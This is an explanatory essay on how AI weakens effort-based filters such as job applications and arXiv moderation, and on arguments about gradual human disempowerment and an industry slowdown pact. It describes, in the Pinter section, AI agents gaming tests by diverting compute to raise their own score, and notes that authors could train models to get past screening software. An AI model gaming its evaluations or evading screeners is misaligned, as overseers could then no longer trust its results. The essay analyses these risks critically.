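In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Without useful proposals, employers relied more on price. Able workers tended to ask for more because their costs were higher, perhaps because they had better uses for their time. Average wages fell by 5 percent. Workers as a group lost 4 percent of their gains from the market, even though they no longer spent time writing. Employers gained slightly because lower wages more than made up for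 weaker workers.

Most of this is a transfer from able workers to less able ones and, to a small extent, to employers. The market as a whole lost only 1 percent of its value. The case is therefore a poor example of a trap in which everyone loses, although each applicant has a reason to use the button whatever the others do.

The simulation also removes more information than AI had removed by 2024. Employers still valued a well-tailored proposal at $15, and they had begun to give reputation more weight. But reputation is a poor substitute, because the researchers estimated that it and everything else visible on a worker's profile explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability. Reputation also doesn't help newcomers, and 84 percent of the later applicants had never won a job on the site.

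Written applications can still be useful when applicants use AI. Galdin and Silbert cite an experiment by Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton in which algorithmic writing help on CVs increased hiring, and suggest that AI improves communication when the writer wants to inform and damages it when the writer wants to persuade. An employer who uses AI to describe a job more clearly attracts more suitable people. Workers could use it to explain which jobs suit them, if there were enough work that they didn't have to claim to be perfect for every job.

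### The flood of scientific papers

Scientific archives have unintentionally relied on the effort of writing a paper to filter submissions. arXiv is a free website where researchers post papers before other scientists have reviewed them. Volunteer moderators check whether each submission is proper research on a suitable subject, but don't review it in depth. Writing for arXiv in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) says that before AI there was a practical limit on how fast anyone could produce independent papers, so moderators had to restrain only the few people who far exceeded it.

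arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The last of these months also produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. On 1 October, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, with no more than three awaiting a decision at once. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

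Submissions rose again that month, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4 percent more than in September, compared with an average monthly increase of about 3 percent over the previous two years. One month is too short to judge the limit's effect, but growth shows no sign of slowing so far.

The limit could still be working. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors send large numbers of poor papers and take up far too much of the moderators' time. If 500 people had each been sending six papers a month, holding them to two would remove 2,000 papers a month, about 5 percent of the total, and ordinary growth could offset that within two months. Moderation waiting times would be a better measure of the limit's success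 than submission counts.

Dietterich says moderators can take days or weeks longer to reach sound papers because of the flood of submissions. A researcher whose university counts publications gains by splitting one study into three papers, but everyone else in the queue then waits a little longer. This would be an incentive trap if most researchers did it against their better judgement. But Dietterich says a minority causes most of the problem, and if that is right, it is closer to prolific authors gaining at the expense of careful ones.

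### How much of the growth is useful

The totals don't separate good papers from thin ones. Between 2016 and 2024, September submissions to arXiv grew by almost 10 percent a year. At that rate, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026, almost 16,000 fewer than it did. AI probably accounts for much of that difference, but some of the extra papers must be useful. Gault notes that researchers use AI to write code, search large datasets and design parts of experiments. All of these uses can help them get sound results sooner.

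arXiv reports more "thin papers of narrow scope", more sets of papers cut from a single study and more dense papers written by AI. It adds that many submissions do not meet its standards, without giving a number. Its moderators see every submission, so their impression deserves some weight, but overworked people also remember the worst cases.

Researchers can count papers with invented references, but this misses papers that have little substance and accurate references. According to ChatAI, a news website, a study in *The Lancet* examined 2.5 million biomedical papers and found fabricated citations in one paper in 2,828 in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026. The rate rose tenfold but was still below 0.5%. If the rate on arXiv is similar, papers with invented references are far too few to explain why submissions doubled.

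The share of submissions that moderators decline each month would be better evidence, provided their standards stay the same. Researchers could also take random samples of papers from 2024 and 2026, remove the dates and ask specialists which ones taught them something. AI has put much more pressure on arXiv's moderators, but until somebody does this, we won't know whether it has reduced the amount of useful science they let through.

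### What replaces effort

Institutions have looked for new filters quickly. arXiv had already tightened its rules three times in the year before it limited submissions.

| Introduced | Rule | Whom it can shut out or delay |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Computer science reviews and position papers need outside peer review first | People with a timely argument who cannot wait for a journal |
| January 2026 | New authors need an endorsement from an established one | Researchers who know nobody in the field |
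| May 2026 | A one-year ban for unchecked AI output | Careless authors |
| October 2026 | Two submissions a month for each submitter | Fast individuals and small groups |

According to The Decoder, arXiv relies on peer review by journals because it lacks the resources to check papers thoroughly itself. But journals depend largely on volunteers, who can also expect a flood of submissions. Endorsement takes arXiv little effort, since established authors do the vetting. Previously, an academic email address was enough, so a capable newcomer could submit without first having to impress anyone.

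arXiv's ban carries a severe penalty but depends on careless mistakes. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist or a note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) describes experts who support the ban but doubt that arXiv can police it at scale. An author can avoid it by checking the references, which is a real improvement, but the paper may remain just as thin.

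A limit on how many papers a person can submit is easy to enforce and requires no judgement about quality, but it treats an excellent third paper the same as a bad one. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that it applies only to the person who submits a paper and not to its other authors, so members of big collaborations can take turns. A researcher who works alone has no such way around the limit. The limit also works only if one person cannot open several accounts. arXiv could prevent that with identity checks, but these would take staff time and exclude people who lack the right documents or have good reason to hide their names.

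Avasthi (2026) objects to the whole approach because researchers who use AI can now get from one result to the next in days, while arXiv has tied the pace of publication to the hours its volunteers can spare. Even rejected papers count toward the limit. Avasthi is right that this could delay good work. But readers' time has not doubled either, so removing the limit would shift part of the work of sorting papers from moderators to readers.

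Some filters exclude people for reasons unrelated to AI or quality. Physics Today reports that arXiv's decision to require an English version of every paper drew more than 45 opposing comments within weeks, which arXiv's administrators called record pushback. They adopted the rule partly because moderators cannot assess papers in languages they don't read. Translation software should make the rule less of a burden than it once would have been.

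Submission fees would filter papers by money instead of effort. A $50 fee would stop papers worth less than $50 to their authors, but money is a bad test of quality. Someone whose university pays a bonus for each publication would gladly pay the fee, while a student with no grant might not submit a good paper.

A refundable deposit would come closer to Spence's condition. Suppose arXiv took $100 and returned it if the moderators accepted the paper. If they accepted 95 percent of sound papers and 40 percent of thin ones, the expected cost would be $5 for a sound paper and $60 for a thin one. Authors who gained between $5 and $60 from a posting would submit only sound papers. The deposit would still exclude people who can't spare $100, and moderators would still have to read the papers, because the filter depends on their judgement.

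AI could do some of that reading at very little cost, but if 30,000 sound papers arrived in a month and the software wrongly rejected 2 percent of them, 600 authors would need a person to hear their appeals. El and Zou trained their models to win over an audience played by another model. To get past the screening software, an author could likewise train a model against a copy of it, or keep revising a paper until it passed. Keeping the software secret would make this harder, but it would also make wrongful rejections harder to challenge.

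Galdin and Silbert suggest that employers could rely less on applications and hire more people for short trials. On Freelancer.com, where the average winning bid before ChatGPT was $113, an employer would lose time as well as money on a bad trial. Workers who need steady income might not be able to afford a series of trials. But a trial tests the work itself instead of something that used to correlate with good work. An applicant who uses AI to do the trial well can usually use it in the job too, so the employer still learns how well the applicant would do the job.

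## Whether these harms could add up to a catastrophe

People have stopped or reduced many of the harms described so far. Australia's government cancelled its unlawful debts, Facebook stopped rewarding anger, and arXiv can quickly change its rules again. Some researchers fear that AI could gradually take away people's ability to correct such harms, so that many limited harms would combine into a permanent one.

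An *existential risk* is a threat of human extinction or another permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. In 2024 the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguished two kinds of existential risk from AI. A decisive risk is a single overwhelming event, such as an AI system seizing power. An accumulative risk builds up from smaller harms that weaken a society "until a triggering event results in irreversible collapse" (quoted by Kulveit and colleagues).

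Suppose a cyberattack shuts down a country's benefits software for a month. Experienced caseworkers could make emergency payments by hand, but if the agency dismissed them years ago, the attack leaves millions of people without money. If hospitals, banks and food suppliers have all made the same choice, the country could fail to recover from an attack it would once have survived.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower route that needs no such trigger, in which people gradually lose influence over the economy, the state and culture until they can't get it back. Everyone might be getting richer while this happens.

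### How one failure could cause the next

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can influence one another for the worse as easily as for the better. We usually expect that influence to keep them in check, as when governments regulate companies, voters remove governments, and newspapers expose both. But tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence both government policy and public attitudes to smoking.

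Their account contains many such connections between the economy, the state and culture. One chain runs as follows:

1. Companies replace employees with AI, so a smaller share of national income goes to wages.
2. The government collects less tax from workers and more from companies that run on AI.
3. Neglecting schools now costs the government little revenue, while offending those companies could cost it a lot.
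4. The companies spend some of their profits lobbying against limits on automation. Most of the largest social media sites belong to firms that invest heavily in AI, so these firms can also influence what voters read about it.
5. The government loosens its rules and companies replace more employees, who now have less money and fewer ways to object.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy, taxing the companies and paying everyone an income, would shift the burden onto the state. People would depend on the government instead of funding it, which would give it more power over them and one less reason to listen to them.

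Pensioners are a partial counterexample. Most don't work and many live largely on state payments, yet politicians in rich democracies court them because they vote. People can therefore lose economic importance without losing political influence. But pensioners live in countries whose governments still need other people's work and taxes, and nobody could cancel an election there without the help of human officials, police and soldiers.

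The danger of the chain depends on how strongly each failure makes the next one more likely. Suppose the economy, the state and culture each have a 20 percent chance of drifting badly away from human interests. If the three are independent, the chance that all three drift is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. Now suppose that a badly drifting economy raises the chance for the state to 60 percent, and that both together raise the chance for culture to 60 percent. The chance of all three is then 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 7.2 percent, nine times as high. Nobody has measured the real probabilities. The examples from Kulveit and colleagues show that harm can spread between sectors, but not how often it does.

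### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of lost influence. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay well off or even get richer, but control a shrinking share of what happens. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks wealthy.

The table gives invented figures for a country in which AI greatly increases production.

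| | Today | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All spending in the economy | 100 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Spending by people | 70 | 200 | 200 |
| People's share of spending | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| Cost of enough food, housing and energy for everyone | 30 | 60 | 220 |
| Left over for people | 40 | 140 | −20 |

In the middle column, people have more than three times as much left over as they do today. But companies mainly serve other companies, because that is where nine tenths of the money comes from. In the last column, demand from automated factories and data centres has raised land and energy prices so much that people can no longer afford what they need, even though their income has almost tripled.

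Culture could follow a similar course. Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever while their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. Harmful ideologies have so far been limited because a movement that destroys its own followers has nobody left to spread it. In the extreme case of absolute disempowerment, ideas could spread between AI systems however much they hurt people.

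Whether relative disempowerment is itself a catastrophe depends on what one values. Kulveit and colleagues regard it as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct most of its resources toward its own ends. Someone who cares mainly about comfort and health might gladly accept relative disempowerment. However, people who had lost their influence would struggle to prevent a move from the middle column to the last one.

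### Larger organisations with fewer people in charge

People's influence could shrink long before AI replaces everybody. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economist Roger Myerson divides workers into networkers, who could do their jobs from home during the pandemic, and caretakers, who had to go out to work. Networkers apply what they know to the text, data and images they receive, then send out new ones. In principle, a generative model could learn to do any of these jobs.

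Myerson contrasts this with earlier inventions. Motors replaced human muscle, but electricity made human brains more useful by carrying information over long distances. Large organisations hired many more people to process information, and the growth of this literate middle class may have helped democracy spread. AI could reverse the trend by letting a few people run large companies and government departments without much staff. In Kulveit and colleagues' terms, implicit alignment would weaken first among the people who carry out a leader's decisions.

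Cheaper administration could also help small organisations. A town council or a ten-person firm could get analysis that only a ministry or multinational can afford now. Myerson's argument therefore depends on whether large organisations gain more than small ones.

Myerson proposes strengthening the local foundations of political institutions. This might work partly because towns will probably need nurses, plumbers and carers for longer than head offices need analysts, so local governments would still have a practical reason to listen to their residents. But it would help much less if towns got their money from a central government that no longer depended on its citizens. Myerson also suggests taxing AI to subsidise education, because employers who can buy AI may pay less for human intelligence.

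### Whether societies would correct the drift

Societies have abolished slavery, banned child labour and brought down dictatorships, often when experts had thought change was impossible. It would be odd to assume they will fail to deal with these harms, especially if AI spreads slowly enough for people to adapt, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that even the worst regimes of the past needed people. Workers could strike, soldiers could refuse to fire, and a system that failed to feed its population eventually collapsed. Automation would weaken these means of correction. The argument is strong for strikes and revolutions, but it does not cover correction through the courts. The people who stopped Robodebt had lawyers and took the government to court, and it conceded once they sued. Independent courts could keep protecting people whose labour nobody needs, as long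 as governments have some reason to obey their rulings.

Another criticism accepts the mechanism but disputes Kulveit and colleagues' assumption that large institutions now serve people fairly well. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), examined 1,779 policy questions and found that ordinary Americans' preferences had almost no independent influence after accounting for what rich people and interest groups wanted. If that is right, AI would have less public influence to destroy, but the public would also be in a worse position to defend what remains. Later researchers pointed out that rich and middle-income Americans agree on most questions, so ordinary people often get what they want anyway. This is a good description of implicit alignment, which would offer ordinary people little protection if the two groups' interests diverged.

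### Whether helpful AI would protect people

People might not have to notice the danger themselves. An AI system that served its user well could warn her that a new law would reduce her influence, explain the law in plain words and write to her representative. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours lists a version of this among the main objections in its profile of gradual disempowerment. The objection is that if people avoid the other dangers of AI, advanced systems may help them avoid this one too. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI delegates that can argue for people's interests.

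Such help would matter most where people are harmed without knowing it, like the farmers who could not explain how Chicago's grain grades cost them money. It would matter less where people already know about the problem. Facebook's data scientists knew about angry reactions, lawyers had warned the Australian government about Robodebt, and every fish farmer in the polluted lake can see the pollution. A warning can get people out of an incentive trap only if they can also make and enforce an agreement. AI may help them do that, but companies and governments will have AI delegates too, and probably better ones.

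### Whether owners and voters would keep control

AI systems don't own companies or vote. Shareholders could dismiss the managers who rely on AI, and voters could elect a government that bans it, so it might seem that people can't lose influence without consenting to it.

Legal control is less useful when exercising it is expensive. 80,000 Hours imagines a company's board that overrules its AI systems and sees the share price fall because the systems had the better strategy. The directors keep their legal powers but will hesitate to use them again. Ownership can also give people less power in a fast-growing economy. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who held most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

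Governments are a more serious obstacle to companies. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 percent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably obeys whoever controls it. Only about 8 of those percentage points come from routes that involve the leader of an AI company alone, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. Most of the rest involves a head of government. These numbers are largely one person's guesses, but the reasoning behind them is sensible, since people have the state to protect them from companies and fewer protections against the state itself. This outcome would transfer power to a few people, whereas in the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues even the leaders may lose control.

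### Whether every sector would drift the same way

The argument that harm spreads from companies to governments to culture depends on a failure in one making the others worse, but it could make them better instead. The Dutch benefits scandal brought down a cabinet, and voters who see companies treat people badly may elect a government that restrains those companies.

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) uses an economic model to show how sectors can move in opposite directions. Each firm has an AI agent that can do useful work or divert computing capacity to something that only raises its own score, such as passing a test without solving the problem. The agent's objective includes both profit and its score. When agents divert more, useful AI work becomes scarcer and therefore more profitable, which gives agents a reason to divert less.

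A shared danger weakens this restraint. Suppose that diversion raises the chance q of a disaster that leaves everyone with only a fraction ρ of their income. The share of profit that a firm can expect to keep is

m = 1 − q + ρq

If ρ is one half, raising q from 10 to 40 percent lowers m from 0.95 to 0.8. The agent then gains less from useful work but just as much from its test score, so it diverts more, which makes the disaster even more likely.

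Pinter then considers an economy with two sectors, such as software and consumer devices. In one numerical case, adding AI to the device sector increases diversion there but also produces more devices. Software becomes relatively scarce, so its price rises and the agents in software firms do more useful work. Diversion across the economy falls. The effect disappears if buyers can easily replace software with devices.

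The example proves that drift in one sector need not spread to others, but it does not show that drift usually stays within one sector. Pinter chose the numbers to demonstrate a possibility, and the model does not include elections or newspapers. Kulveit and colleagues also have a reply that does not depend on one sector corrupting another. Companies, ministries and publishers all have a reason to adopt cheap AI labour at the same time, so all of them could come to need people less even if they failed in different ways.

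### Whether AI developers can slow down together

All of these objections assume that people who see a danger can act on it together. AI developers are a useful test of this assumption, because they understand the technology and several of their leaders have supported slowing it down. By the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. The Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that no company felt able to slow down alone.

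This is a prisoner's dilemma only if each company would keep racing when its rivals slowed down. Suppose a company values a race at 2, a joint slowdown at 4, and slowing down alone at 0. If racing while its rivals slow down is worth 3, the company wants to keep an agreement to slow down and, like the farmers of Palanpur, needs only proof that the others are keeping it too. If racing while they slow down is worth 5, it will cheat unless it expects a penalty greater than 1. According to the legal publication Lawfare, Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. If Anthropic means this, its position is closer to that of the farmers, but the statement doesn't prove what it would do if it could gain a large lead.

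On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. He also suggested that the government issue a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety discussions between companies. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the proposals the same day. Two days later, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day, a colleague of his confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

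On 18 September four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, accusing the four companies of agreeing to improve competing products more slowly, which they say violates America's main antitrust law (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They want triple damages and a court order. Their complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not internal documents, and cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. It does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The subscribers accept that a company may slow down on its own, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

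The dispute is difficult because an agreement to slow AI development could both free companies from a competitive trap and benefit them at their customers' expense. Subscribers would pay the same price for products that improve more slowly, much as tenants pay more when landlords stop competing. Unlike a price cartel, however, a slowdown could also make everybody safer, including people who have never used a chatbot. Antitrust law protects competition among companies and is poorly suited to weighing that safety against the loss to subscribers, which is a good reason for a legislature to decide.

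AI companies may also have commercial motives for wanting a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company has an interest in everyone slowing down. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The companies may not need an exemption, at least for narrower cooperation. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

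So far, the restraints on AI companies are mostly promises. On 29 September, the heads of the largest companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. It proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside the companies, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. The lawsuit still seems to be at an early stage.

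This is less hopeless than Critch's stories, in which competitive pressure overcomes every obstacle. Rival companies have admitted the problem in public, and the law can be changed. But the companies have not yet shown that they can make binding agreements with one another, even though there are only a few of them and their leaders say they want to.

### What to measure

All the evidence so far comes from societies that need human labour. Robodebt shows what can happen when one department stops needing its staff to agree, but the ministers in charge still needed voters, taxpayers and judges. Oil states need their citizens' taxes less than other countries do, but they still need people to work as soldiers and officials. No experiment can remove every such need at once, so estimates of the danger are judgements. Critch wrote in 2024 that there was a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually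 give up control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, while 80,000 Hours says the likelihood of such scenarios is very uncertain.

Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise during the first part of automation, then collapse before it is complete. Rising wages would therefore be compatible with both the hopeful forecast and the catastrophic one.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of income, the decisions and spending that companies leave to AI, and the use of AI in lobbying and lawmaking. Measuring how well people can still correct an institution would also help.

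| Early sign | What would be worrying | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of national income, steady in the US for over a century | A large, lasting fall | People may own more shares instead |
| Government revenue from taxes on work | A fall followed by cuts to schools and health care | An ageing population also reduces it |
| Company spending that no person approves | Growth from routine orders to major investments | A formal approval may involve no real check |
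| Officials' decisions to overrule software | Fewer of them, with as many errors as before | Better software needs less correction |
| Time between the discovery of an error and its correction | A steady increase across many agencies | Agencies may be finding harder errors |

Government agencies could test directly whether they are still able to stop using an AI system. They could switch it off for a week in a few randomly chosen offices, with advance warning and emergency help ready, and see whether the staff can still do the work. An agency can still give up the software if the work gets done slowly, but it has lost that choice if nobody remembers how to do the work, even if the software has never made a mistake.
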